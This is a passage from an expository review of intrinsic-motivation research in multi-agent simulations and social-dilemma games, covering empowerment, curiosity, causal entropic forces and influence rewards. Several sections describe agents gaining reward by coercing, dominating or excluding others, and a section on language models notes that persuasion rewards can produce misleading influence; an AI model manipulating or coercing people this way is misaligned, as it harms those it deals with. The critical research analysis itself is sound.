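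The simulated agents act over many time steps, so each can divide its power budget among different patterns of action. Some patterns move the sensor a lot, while the effects of others are too small to distinguish from the noise. The standard method, called water-filling, gives power first to the patterns with the least noise for their strength, just as water poured into an uneven basin fills the deepest parts first. But A's best division depends on the noise from B, which depends on how B has divided its own budget. The program therefore finds A's best division while holding everyone else's fixed, does the same for each other agent in turn, and repeats the cycle until the divisions stop changing and form a Nash equilibrium.

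This equilibrium covers only the imagined test actions that the program uses to measure empowerment. Each agent chooses its real action by assuming that everyone else will do nothing and taking the action that most raises its own empowerment at the next moment. The agents therefore can't bargain, retaliate or anticipate a reply, so any truce they reach comes from the mechanics of their world.

### Two linked pendulums

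The smallest group consists of two pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each agent controls one pendulum by applying a limited torque, or turning force, at its hinge. It senses only that pendulum's angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. A pendulum has the most influence over its future angle when it is balanced upright, because a tiny push there grows into a large swing, so both agents move toward that position.

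Shah and colleagues varied the two torque limits and recorded which pendulums ended up within one radian (57 degrees) of vertical. When one agent was much stronger, it usually stood upright and held the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were comparable, both could rise together. Neither rose when the torque limits were below about 0.5 units.

Both agents have high empowerment in the joint outcome, which the paper describes as cooperation, but each usually has less than a dominant agent has when its neighbour is much weaker. The equally strong agents share the top because neither can keep the other away from it, which fits the prediction that B is safe from A only while B can fight back. Neither agent passes up a gain for the sake of the pair, so this isn't the kind of cooperation that a social dilemma tests for.

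In another version, the right-hand agent maximises the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, while the left-hand agent stays selfish. The left-hand agent now reaches the top over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it would be too weak to rise if both were selfish. Giving the right-hand agent more torque widens the range further. Only the right-hand agent's objective has changed, so the weaker pendulum's failure in the selfish runs wasn't simply due to its own lack of strength. It also depended on its stronger neighbour's objective.

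Shah and colleagues told the right-hand agent whom to serve, though, so its help is no evidence about self-directed agents.

### A flock that splits in two

The larger experiment uses a flock of 125 agents, based on a 1995 model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues. In that model, every agent moves at a constant speed and turns towards the average heading of its neighbours. Physicists measure the result with an order parameter,

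$$\phi = \left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat v_i\right|,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is an arrow of length 1 in agent $i$'s direction of travel. It is 1 if everyone moves the same way and 0 if the directions cancel out. With nothing but the alignment rule, $\phi$ quickly approaches 1. The agents' average empowerment falls at the same time, because each agent's sensor registers its own heading and the neighbours keep pulling that heading back into line.

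Shah and colleagues then let the agents control their own turning to maximise their own empowerment, with the alignment rule still in force. Empowerment stayed much higher, and the order parameter $\phi$ stayed near 0. The flock was still organised. It first formed thin filaments, then formed a band around the simulated world (which wraps around at the edges) and divided into two streams moving in opposite directions. Two equal streams have the same $\phi$ as a crowd moving at random, so the pattern could not have been detected from $\phi$ alone.

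In an appendix, 99 agents maximise the empowerment of one leader, while the leader maximises its own. The leader's empowerment rises, and the 99 line up with one another while the leader moves in the opposite direction. Shah and colleagues describe this as the group sacrificing its freedom of direction so that the leader can be different.

A simplified version of the alignment rule helps explain why a leader would have more control when it moves against the crowd. Suppose an agent turns slightly, by an angle $\delta$, while $k_+$ of its neighbours are going its way and $k_-$ are going the opposite way. The neighbours' pull then changes $\delta$ at a rate proportional to

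$$-(k_+-k_-)\,\delta.$$

If all ten neighbours agree with the agent, its turn soon dies away. If they split five and five, their pulls cancel and the turn lasts. If all ten oppose the agent, the turn grows, like the effect of a small push on a pendulum balanced upright. The leader's followers therefore put it in the most sensitive position available. Similar reasoning probably explains part of the selfish flock's behaviour where the two streams meet, but not deep inside a stream, where most neighbours agree.

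The leader experiment also shows that the outcome depends heavily on whose empowerment the objective counts. An objective can count only the empowerment of others and still leave 99 out of 100 agents with less control over where they go.

### Flocks that move together

An earlier simulation with a very similar objective gave nearly the opposite result. In *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, Charlesworth and Turner (2019) used future state maximisation, under which an agent moves to keep as many different future views as possible within reach. Their agents are discs on an endless plane. Each has a ring of 40 sensors, and each sensor registers whether another disc blocks the view in its direction. At every step, an agent can go straight ahead at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right.

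With a horizon of four steps, there are $5^4 = 625$ possible sequences of moves. The agent predicts what it would see along each one, assuming that everyone else carries straight on. It then counts the distinct views that would follow each of its five first moves and makes the move with the highest count.

Groups of 50 such agents stay close together and move in almost the same direction, with $\phi$ at about 0.98, which is within 1% of a typical value for flocks of starlings. The objective produces this order because it rewards only future variety, and nearby agents that travel together can rearrange themselves in many ways within a few steps. An agent that left the group would see an empty plane whatever it did.

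The discs also collide 100 to 1,000 times less often than in a control. Charlesworth and Turner present this as emerging from the principle without anyone having programmed it, and it is true that no force pushes the discs apart and that they can overlap without damage. But the modellers chose a rule that makes an agent, when it plans ahead, treat a collision as the end of that possible future, so every path that includes one loses all its later views. The agent therefore keeps clear of its neighbours to preserve its own future views, a reason it would not have without this rule.

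In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), Charlesworth's co-author Matthew Turner replaced the count with an entropy, so that the agents prefer futures in which different views occur about equally often. Fast agents with moderate turning ability again form bird-like flocks. With other speeds and turning rates, the same objective produces disordered groups like swarms of insects, or clusters that rotate like some schools of fish. Because the order depends on how fast the agents move and turn, it is not evidence that they are prosocial.

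Matthew Turner also made the agents less certain about where their neighbours would go. Uncertainty of about 5 to 7 degrees a step roughly halved the flock's remaining disorder. This matched how much the agents actually wobbled, so it probably improved their predictions. The flock broke down at about 45 degrees of uncertainty in the predictions, but at only about 12 degrees of noise in the movements. An agent can therefore account well for its neighbours' likely movements, and the group can run more smoothly as a result, even though the agent's objective doesn't include its neighbours' interests.

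### Crowding and taking turns

If neighbours can add to an agent's options as well as reduce them, there may be a best number of neighbours. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv looked for this number in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). They began with two agents on an 8-by-8 grid that could block each other's moves. Empowerment rose only when the agents could collide and also had some information about each other's position. An agent that can block a neighbour and see the effect has one more thing to influence, like the pushable box in the earlier grid. Empowerment fell again when the agents were so large that they collided most of the time.

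They then filled a larger grid with agents that moved at random. Empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, where agents had something to interact with and still had room to move. For agents that could adjust their actions to what they sensed, the density that maximized empowerment depended on the sensor. Empowerment therefore gives agents a reason to seek company, but only up to a point. In an already crowded grid, an additional agent lowers everyone's empowerment.

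In the last experiment, 1,000 agents moved towards whatever sensor readings had so far accompanied the highest empowerment. They formed dense clusters, sometimes with a ring of agents around them like a membrane. The structures eventually dissolved because the agents' new behaviour changed the statistics it was based on. Capdepuy and colleagues conclude that maximising empowerment may be a good drive towards collaboration. However, they measured mutual gain and didn't test whether an agent would profit at another's expense if given the opportunity.

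In a paper from 2012, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, asked when coordination pays. They treated two agents as senders who share a single receiver, the next state of the world $R$. If the agents choose their actions $A$ and $B$ independently, the most information that the pair can send is

$$C_{\text{total}} = \max_{p(a)p(b)} I(A,B;R).$$

If two agents can coordinate, the maximum runs over all joint distributions $p(a,b)$ and may be higher. In one example, each agent in a corridor can step left, step right or stay put. When the two start side by side, coordination raises their joint capacity from 2.5 to about 2.58 bits. With one empty cell between them, it rises from about 2.92 to 3 bits. With two empty cells between them, they can't get in each other's way and coordination adds nothing. It also adds nothing at any of these distances if the agents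 can't stay put.

Agents sometimes benefit from taking turns. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. If they agree, the result is the number they chose, and if they disagree, a coin flip decides it. A shared signal lets them alternate, with one sending information at its full rate while the other avoids interfering. They can then divide influence over the result in ways they couldn't if they acted independently.

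Capdepuy and colleagues expect that empowerment-driven agents would often coordinate spontaneously because they would benefit from it. Their calculations don't establish this, since they cover only a single step, with agents that see everything and a common signal supplied in advance. They say it's unclear whether the results extend further. They also calculate capacity for the pair rather than for each agent, and a strong agent that could send at its full rate all the time would have no reason to give the other a turn.

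### Why similar objectives produce different groups

All these agents try to keep their own options open, yet the groups they form have little in common.

| Simulation | What an agent's sensor registers | How others affect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked pendulums (*Multi-Agent Empowerment*) | Its own angle | They pull on a tendon | One dominates, both rise or neither does |
| Flock with an alignment rule (*Multi-Agent Empowerment*) | Its own heading | They pull it towards their heading | Two opposing streams |
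| Discs with vision (Charlesworth and Turner) | Where other discs block its view | They change what it sees | One aligned group |
| Crowded grid (Capdepuy and colleagues) | How many agents are nearby | They occupy cells | Temporary clusters and rings |

The sensor probably explains much of the difference between the two flocks. A disc with vision can see only other discs, so having neighbours gives it options. For an agent that senses only its own heading, neighbours just interfere. But the flocks also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to the sensor. One has a built-in alignment rule and a world that wraps around, while the other has neither, and their agents' objectives are similar but not identical.

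The effect of relative strength is clearest in the pendulums, where changing the torque turns a shared outcome into domination under the same objective. The horizon also matters. In Charlesworth and Turner's flock of 50, agents that look fewer than four steps ahead drift away from the group increasingly often. Even with a suitable horizon, a flock that starts too scattered splits into smaller ones, because the agents can't foresee the compact arrangement that would give them more options.

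How well a flock aligns doesn't show whether its members are considerate or selfish. Agents in Vicsek's original model align without any objective, the discs align because each maximises its own future views, and the 99 followers align because they all serve one leader. If the followers were perfectly aligned and the leader moved in exactly the opposite direction, the order parameter would be $(99-1)/100 = 0.98$, about the same as in the flock of discs, so we couldn't use that number alone to tell a group of equals from a leader and its followers. To find out whether the members do well, we would have to measure each one's options. We would also have to test whether any agent helps the others when it must give up something of its own to do so, to find out whether it cares about them.

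### The discs that "cooperated"

The most famous claim of this kind comes from Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*. They proposed a force that pushes a physical system towards states from which its future could take many different paths:

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}.$$

$S_c$ is the entropy of the paths the system could follow over a time $\tau$ from its present state $X$, and $T_c$ sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system toward states that leave more future paths open to it. In simulations, it pushed a particle to the middle of a box and made a cart swing up a pole and balance it.

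Wissner-Gross and Freer modelled their "social cooperation puzzle" on tests in which two chimpanzees, rooks or elephants have to pull both ends of a rope at the same time to bring something within reach. Two discs sit in separate compartments, each with a small handle. A string connects the handles and runs around a bar that carries a third disc. When the force acted on the two discs, they lined up and pushed down on the handles together. This brought the third disc within reach, and they began to knock it about. Wissner-Gross and Freer concluded that social cooperation can emerge spontaneously from a simple physical process.

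The puzzle was designed to require teamwork. The masses and drag made pulling together work much better than pulling alone, and the starting positions meant the discs had to coordinate their timing. This is reasonable in a test of coordination, since animal researchers design their tests the same way. It becomes a problem when the result is taken as evidence of how such agents treat each other in general.

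A bigger problem is that Wissner-Gross and Freer's objective measures the diversity of paths over the whole system, including parts on which the force doesn't act. Each disc therefore responds to an entropy that includes the other disc's possible movements as well as its own. This couples the discs, much as including the pet's location in the path-entropy agent's state couples the agent to the pet. The discs have a common interest from the start, so neither can gain by defecting. The simulation shows coordination between partners whose interests coincide, which is a much weaker result than cooperation in a social dilemma.

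Critics at the time mostly objected to the interpretation of the simulations. In a *New Yorker* article reposted by the blog phymath999 (2014), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that the examples were handpicked and that the right behaviour emerged only because of how each simulation was set up. They pointed out that apes offered a grape or a cucumber take the grape and don't wait forever to keep both options open. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *link causal entropic forces* made a similar point about the paper's tool-use example, arguing that the discs are labelled a hand, a tool and a piece of food only after someone sees where they end up. The same objection applies to calling two discs partners.

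In *Stuck in the middle again*, the science writer Philip Ball (2013) defended the paper as exploratory physics, since physicists often ask what would happen if the world followed a different rule. But he thought a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up went too far by comparing the cooperating particles with cooperating animals.

A more technical objection concerns whether the force exists at all. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, showed that if time moves in discrete steps and the whole state is visible, the entropy of a system's future path is a sum of contributions from each step, which depend only on the noise:

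$$s_t(x) = \tfrac12\log\big(2\pi\det\nu(t,x)\big)+\tfrac12,$$

where $\nu$ measures how strong the noise is and in which directions. If the noise is the same everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy and there is nothing to push the system anywhere. Kappen says that this applies to the published examples, and that the elastic walls don't help. The argument can fail if part of the state is hidden, which Kappen thinks might account for the cooperation puzzle but not for the particle or the pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't mention hidden state as a condition. Until someone settles which feature of the puzzle makes the discs work together, it is hard to say what objective they were following, let alone whether it would make other agents cooperate.

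Kappen's objection doesn't apply to empowerment. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that a version of the force that depends on an agent's own actions would maximise how strongly those actions affect the future, and would discard variability that the agent can't control. Even if the noise is the same everywhere, a push can have a larger effect in some places than in others, as it does when a pendulum is upright.

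### Calculated and learned behaviour

Most of these agents don't learn. Shah and colleagues give theirs the equations of motion, and Charlesworth and Turner's discs have a ready-made rule for predicting one another. Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network on 10 million of the discs' decisions, and it reproduced the flocking closely. But the network learned to copy moves the original program had already computed, rather than learning that flocking keeps options open. The 1,000 agents in the crowded grid come closest to learning, because they estimate empowerment from accumulated experience, but they can still simulate every move before choosing one.

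Bad training therefore can't explain what happened to the weaker pendulum, but systems that have to learn how their world works, without being given its equations, might behave quite differently. *Scaling Empowered Agents* shows that such learning is possible in a demanding world. Its agents learn a set of skills, and the number of different skills they can carry out from a given state gives a lower bound on their empowerment in that state. But the paper tests them in Crafter, a single-player game, so it doesn't show whether agents that learn to maximise their own empowerment would hold each other down. Shah and colleagues name training with their multi-agent objective as the next step.

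## Training experiments in social dilemmas

Experiments that train agents in social dilemmas are less exact than small simulations because the agents have to learn how their world works. But they involve a real conflict of interest, since agents can often earn more reward by exploiting one another.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of this research uses two games. Both put a few agents, usually five, on a grid where an agent earns one point for each apple it collects. Each agent sees only the area around itself.

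Cleanup is a public goods game. Apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river some distance away and slows their growth until it stops. The game starts with no apples and none growing, so an agent has to clean the river before there are any to pick. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans, so each agent does best if the others clean.

In Harvest, agents pick apples from a shared supply that they can exhaust. Apples regrow faster where there are more apples nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a group whose members all pick as fast as they can collects about 400 apples. The group would collect more if everyone held back, but an agent that holds back alone leaves its apples to the others.

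In the usual versions, agents can also fire a beam at each other. A shot costs the shooter 1 point and its target 50.

Neither game has a "cooperate" move, so *Fairness over Equality* (2026) explains that researchers have to decide which behaviour counts as cooperation, such as leaving sparse patches alone in Harvest. Most papers avoid this problem by measuring collective reward, the sum of all agents' points. This is a reasonable score because both games give the group more when everyone cooperates, but a group can also raise it in other ways.

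One way to raise the collective reward is to remove competitors. In a version of Harvest where the beam removes its target from play for a while, trained agents learn to use it strategically, and the apples last because fewer agents are picking them. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes this result as sustainability through exclusion, without voluntary restraint. The total also rises if one agent never learns to pick apples. Another way is to stop shooting. Each hit lowers the collective reward by 51 points, so a group that shoots less can gain as much as it would from dozens of extra apples. Even selfish agents have a reason to do this, because shooting lowers their own reward.

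The total also doesn't show how the agents divide the apples. Some researchers therefore multiply the total by $1-G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone earns the same. Suppose five agents earn 100 points in total. If each earns 20, the adjusted score is 100. If two agents earn 50 each while the other three clean the river and earn nothing, $G$ is 0.6 and the adjusted score is 40.

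### A reward for influence

The best-known intrinsic reward in these games pays an agent for changing what other agents do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give agent $k$ the reward

$$r_t^k = \alpha\, e_t^k + \beta\, c_t^k,$$

where $e$ is the extrinsic reward from the game, $c$ is the influence reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

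To calculate $c$, the program first looks at what another agent $j$ is likely to do, given what $k$ has just done. It then replaces $k$'s action with others that $k$ could have taken and works out what $j$ would have done in each case. The average of these answers, weighted by how likely $k$ was to take each action, describes how $j$ would behave without taking $k$ into account. The reward is the distance between the two predictions, added up over all the other agents:

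$$c_t^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big].$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose that $k$ is equally likely to move or stay still, and that $j$ goes north 90% of the time if $k$ moves and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Averaged over $k$'s two actions, $j$ goes north half the time. The divergence of either 90% or 10% from 50% is 0.53 bits, so $k$ earns 0.53 for either action. If $j$ ignored $k$, the reward would be zero.

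Averaged over many steps, the influence reward is the mutual information between the two agents' actions. It is related to effective empowerment, but uses another agent's behaviour in place of the world's next state. The formula does not account for whether $j$ gains or loses by responding.

Jaques and colleagues tested three versions of the influence reward. In the basic version, only some agents earn the reward, and the program calculates it directly from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents send each other symbols and earn the reward for messages that change what the listeners do. In the third, each agent learns to predict the others and uses its predictions to estimate its influence, so the agents can train independently.

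They compared these agents with others trained by the same algorithm, A3C, but rewarded only for apples. They also trained agents with the same extra abilities but no influence reward. For instance, one control group could see the others' actions, and another could send messages but learned what to send only from the game's points. This is a good design because it separates the effect of the reward from that of the additional information. The influence agents earned higher collective rewards than their controls in both games.

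| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, basic | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Inequity aversion penalises an agent when its payoff differs from those of the others, so agents must be able to see each other's payoffs. The influence reward doesn't require this, which is its main practical advantage. However, no single version of the influence reward beats inequity aversion in both games.

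The weights also needed tuning. In the basic version, the best $\beta$ was 0.146 for Cleanup and 0.224 for Harvest, and the best Cleanup setting also rewarded agents for being influenced. The scores come from five runs with the best settings found by a random search. Jaques and colleagues show that the advantage holds across each model's five best settings, so it isn't due to one lucky choice. But "best" seems to mean the highest collective reward. If so, the researchers chose the influence agents partly for how well the group did.

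One trained agent in Cleanup learned to signal by moving. The others wandered while they waited for apples, but this agent moved only to fetch one. A neighbour that couldn't see the apple could infer from the movement that there was one, and a neighbour at the river could infer from the agent's stillness that no apples had grown yet. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees. The agent gained influence because its signals were useful to its neighbours.

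In a separate test, one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either release it or just eat apples, which never run out. Once trained, agents rewarded only for apples never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. This helps the trapped agent, but the helper gives up almost no apples and earns influence by changing what the other agent does. Locking a free agent in the box would also change that agent's behaviour. Jaques and colleagues didn't include that option, or a shortage of apples that would make the freed agent a competitor.

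### Influence by force

The formula for influence could reward coercion just as well as a useful signal. Suppose that an agent in Harvest always turns towards its neighbour before firing, and the neighbour has learned to run when it does. The neighbour's behaviour now depends heavily on which way the agent turns, so the agent earns a large influence reward. It may also earn extrinsic reward by collecting the apples the neighbour left behind.

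Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way", and that whether the reward leads to cooperation may depend on the environment and on the balance between the two weights. The reward increased the group's earnings in these two games, but this doesn't show that it would do so wherever agents can threaten each other.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages avoids the problem. A listener can ignore a message and learns how to act from the game's points alone, so it should respond only to messages that help it earn more points. In 100 runs with different settings, agents that were more open to influence earned more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They add that lying doesn't benefit an agent in their experiments because the same agents keep meeting and the others would stop listening to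 a liar. This might not be true of agents that meet only once.

This argument rules out empty talk but not threats. If a message reliably means "leave or I'll shoot", a listener that leaves gets more reward than one that stays, so the message is useful to it in the required sense, even though it would have been better off without the sender. To rule out threats, we would have to compare the listener's reward with what it would get if the sender were absent, and a correlation among listeners doesn't measure this difference.

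### Better baselines

The influence reward had more mixed results in later comparisons. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi (2023), in *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested it against their own method, EMuReL, which adjusts inequity aversion for how much each agent has affected the environment. In Cleanup, influence agents earned a total of 554 points, 14% more than the 484 earned by agents trained on apples alone. In Harvest, they earned 476, 24% less than the 622 for apples alone. EMuReL scored higher than both in each game, with 663 in Cleanup and 686 in Harvest.

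These results show that the influence reward's benefit is fragile. They don't cleanly refute it, because Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi didn't tune the settings, used only four agents and five runs in Harvest, and were testing the influence reward as a rival to their own method.

Scores for selfish baseline agents in Cleanup vary widely between studies. Jaques and colleagues' selfish agents earned 89 points. Alamiyan-Harandi and Ramazi's earned 484 with a different learning algorithm, PPO, which is more than any of the influence agents earned in Jaques and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues' selfish agents, trained in yet another way, earned about zero. The implementations differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but changing the algorithm can apparently matter more than adding an intrinsic reward. Since PPO doesn't give agents a concern for others, a higher score alone doesn't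 show that an intrinsic reward does.

### Curiosity in the same games

Researchers have tested curiosity in these games less often, with weaker results. Heemskerk (2020) combined curiosity with empowerment and trained agents in Cleanup and Harvest for a Utrecht University master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic motivation made a significant difference. However, Heemskerk used PPO without tuning its settings, and it failed in Harvest with or without intrinsic rewards. The Harvest experiment therefore can't show much about the effect of those rewards, and the thesis is only weak evidence that curiosity has no effect.

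Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, tuning every method. Their curious agents earn the usual points for apples plus a reward for prediction error. Other agents earn the influence reward. Agents in a third group see their companions' payoffs and aim for a set balance between those and their own.

In Cleanup, the curious agents did about as well as the influence agents, and both were only slightly better than agents trained on apples alone. The agents that took others' payoffs into account did best by a large margin. In Harvest, most methods did about equally well.

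Curiosity did as well as a reward designed for social situations, even though it has nothing specifically to do with other agents. If both help by roughly the same small amount, the help may come from something they share, such as more varied behaviour early in training. But Xiang and colleagues trained their agents for at most a million steps, because the study was about learning quickly. Jaques and colleagues took at least 20 million steps just to phase in the basic influence reward, so longer training might have revealed a difference between the two rewards.

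Groups that cleaned up more waste earned more points (correlation 0.88). The best curious group and the best group that considered others' payoffs both had three agents that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate. The second group did better because its agents were more specialised and better at their jobs. The same division of labour can therefore arise whether or not an agent's reward includes others' payoffs.

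Agents in Harvest all have an interest in keeping the apples growing, but each is still tempted to take them before the others do. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) measured the payoffs in a two-agent version and found a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Xiang and colleagues describe Harvest as a "pure-motive" game because of the shared interest, but these payoffs make it a better test of cooperation than that label implies.

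*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards for curiosity and influence to help groups of agents explore better. The method is not meant to make agents cooperate against their own interest.

### Potential influence within a team

The influence reward depends on what agents actually do, so an agent that has found the best action and always takes it earns nothing. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, put the maximisation back in. Their transfer empowerment is the most information that $k$'s action could carry into $j$'s next action:

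$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I(A^j_{t+1}; A^k_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\omega^k$ is a hypothetical policy, used only to calculate the maximum. Agent $k$ can do the same thing every time, as long as $j$ would react if $k$ did something else. They also tested joint empowerment, the information that all the agents' actions together could carry into the next state.

Adding these quantities to the reward helped with several kinds of teamwork. In one task, a speaker that can see the target and the obstacles guides a listener with a small set of symbols. In the harder version, the listener reached the target in 61% of runs, compared with 41% for a standard method and 32% for the influence reward. In another task, where three agents have to spread out over three landmarks, joint empowerment raised the success rate from 81% to 96% and cut collisions from 53% to 13%. Three simulated cars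 also collided less than half as often at junctions, because they reacted earlier and gave way.

All the agents in these tasks share one team reward, so none can gain at another's expense. The tasks therefore test competence at coordination, not cooperation in a social dilemma, even when a behavior such as a car giving way looks considerate. Van der Heiden and colleagues themselves point out that empowerment does not depend on whether a reaction is good, and they rely on the task reward to select the good ones.

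*Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by much the same team, compares transfer empowerment with the standard method. In an easy task, transfer empowerment left the listener almost twice as far from its target. In a hard one, it brought the listener closer and more than halved the obstacle hits. When the researchers fixed the speaker's symbol and watched where the listener went, they found that the speaker controlled the listener almost perfectly. This is ideal when the two have the same goal, but if their goals differed, the same training would have produced an obedient listener that the speaker could exploit. The team leaves competitive and mixed settings to future work.

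### What evolution had to share

So far the designers have written the intrinsic reward by hand. Wang and colleagues let it evolve instead, to find out whether selection would produce a reward that favours cooperation. They trained a population of 50 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or Harvest. Each agent's total reward was

$$r_i = r_i^E + u_i(\mathbf{f}_i),$$

where $r_i^E$ is its own extrinsic reward and $u_i$ comes from a tiny neural network. The inputs $\mathbf{f}_i$ describe how much each player, including the agent itself, has earned recently or expects to earn. The network could therefore evolve to make other agents' success rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant. Agents learned how to play within their lifetimes, while selection slowly changed the reward networks.

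Altruism didn't appear when each agent had its own reward network and selection favoured the agents that scored highest. These agents did no better than agents without the network in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest, where they also shot each other more than the successful groups did. They could see the others' scores, but a network that made an agent care about those scores would have lowered that agent's own score, so selection would have favoured more selfish networks.

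Two changes produced cooperation. The first was to group agents by how cooperative they had recently been, so that cooperators mostly met other cooperators. This worked only if the agents also had reward networks. The second was to give all five players in a game the same reward network and select networks by the total the group earned, while the agents' policies still competed individually. Even with randomly chosen partners, the shared networks did as well as grouping agents by cooperativeness and as well as the hand-written inequity aversion.

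The successful networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find others' rewards rewarding. Harvest needed a more complicated network, perhaps because an agent there also has to be wary of others taking too much.

Rewards like these depend on other agents' payoffs, whereas curiosity and empowerment are self-directed. They also don't show that altruism appears spontaneously, because Wang and colleagues had to supply either a way for cooperators to find each other or selection on the group's total payoff. A researcher who tries many weights for an influence reward and keeps those with the highest collective reward is applying a milder form of group selection by hand.

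### When "intrinsic" means something else

The results are easy to misquote because the field uses "intrinsic" broadly. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) notes that in reinforcement learning, intrinsic motivation normally means any interpretable term a researcher adds to the reward. That definition covers the agents' goal in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which is to make everyone's future rewards higher and more equal.

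Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, report that intrinsic rewards greatly increase cooperation, but theirs is the payoff an agent would get by playing against a copy of itself. In one of their games, two players have four coins each and can keep them or put them in a pot. The pot grows by half, and the players split it equally. Contributing always costs a player one coin on balance. Against a copy that does the same thing, though, contributing gives 6 coins and keeping gives 4. If the real game has weight $\beta$ and the imagined one $1-\beta$, contributing pays whenever

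$$2(1-\beta) > \beta,$$

or $\beta < 2/3$, leaving aside reputation and uncertainty. Such a reward changes the game so that cooperation is in the agent's interest. That may be a useful thing to do, but it has no bearing on curiosity or empowerment.

### Language models rewarded for persuasion

Recent experiments apply the idea of influence to language models, mostly in social deduction games. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of *Among Us*, in which crewmates must work out which player is secretly killing them. After each discussion message, the program checks whom every crewmate would vote out. A speaker earns a reward if its message makes the other crewmates more likely to vote out the killer. The models also earn rewards for winning and for identifying the killer themselves.

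The crewmate models learned to accuse suspects and present evidence, and they won twice as often as models trained with standard reinforcement learning. But the training program had access to the culprit's identity and rewarded the models only for persuading others of the truth. A general influence reward would be just as high for getting an innocent crewmate thrown out. The crewmates also win or lose together, so a speaker has no reason to mislead its own side.

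*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) separates the ability to read other players from the ability to influence them. It warns that training for influence alone risks "effective but misaligned influence", since a reward for persuasion can make a model more persuasive without making its claims more accurate. Influencing others with misleading arguments raises the same problem as coercing them with a beam. A reward for agreement may similarly produce conformity instead of useful coordination.

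Neither study gives a language model curiosity or influence as its only reward in a game where it could gain by harming its partners.

### What the extrinsic reward hides

In almost all of these experiments, agents earn points for the task as well as an intrinsic reward, and the score is their total task points. An intrinsic reward that makes agents better at the task will therefore raise the score even if it doesn't make them more considerate.

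Exploration is the most obvious way for this to happen. An agent alone in Cleanup would have to clean the river to get any apples. It earns nothing while it cleans, so a purely selfish agent may never discover the connection. A curious agent is more likely to go to the river and find out what the cleaning beam does, and it can then keep cleaning to get apples. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* gives a simple example with only one agent and nobody else to benefit. In a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one, an agent trained on that reward alone never found it. With curiosity added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

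Agents that react to each other also coordinate better. They collide less and waste less time, which raises everyone's earnings when their interests agree. An influence reward may also make learning more stable. Jaques and colleagues suggest that by tying agents' actions together, it reduces the random variation in their learning updates.

Some of these explanations are easy to test. One way is to remove the intrinsic reward after training and let the agents continue to learn. If they go on cleaning, the reward helped them discover a behaviour that the environment already rewarded, and if they stop, the intrinsic reward was sustaining it. Another is to put a trained agent among fixed cooperators, where free-riding is easy, and see whether it does its share. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), whose agents use estimates of what others earn, also checks whether any gain comes merely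 from rescaling the reward, by giving some agents a reward that is rescaled in the same way but contains no information about others.

### The missing experiment

The best test would remove the extrinsic reward altogether. The nearest existing experiment is the one with two curiosity-driven *Pong* players, whose rallies earned no points and eventually grew long enough to break the game's emulator. But the two players shared the first layers of their neural network, and the program chose both players' moves as one combined action, so the setup is closer to a single agent controlling both paddles than to two agents cooperating. A long rally also harms neither player, so the experiment could not test whether curious agents refrain from harming each other.

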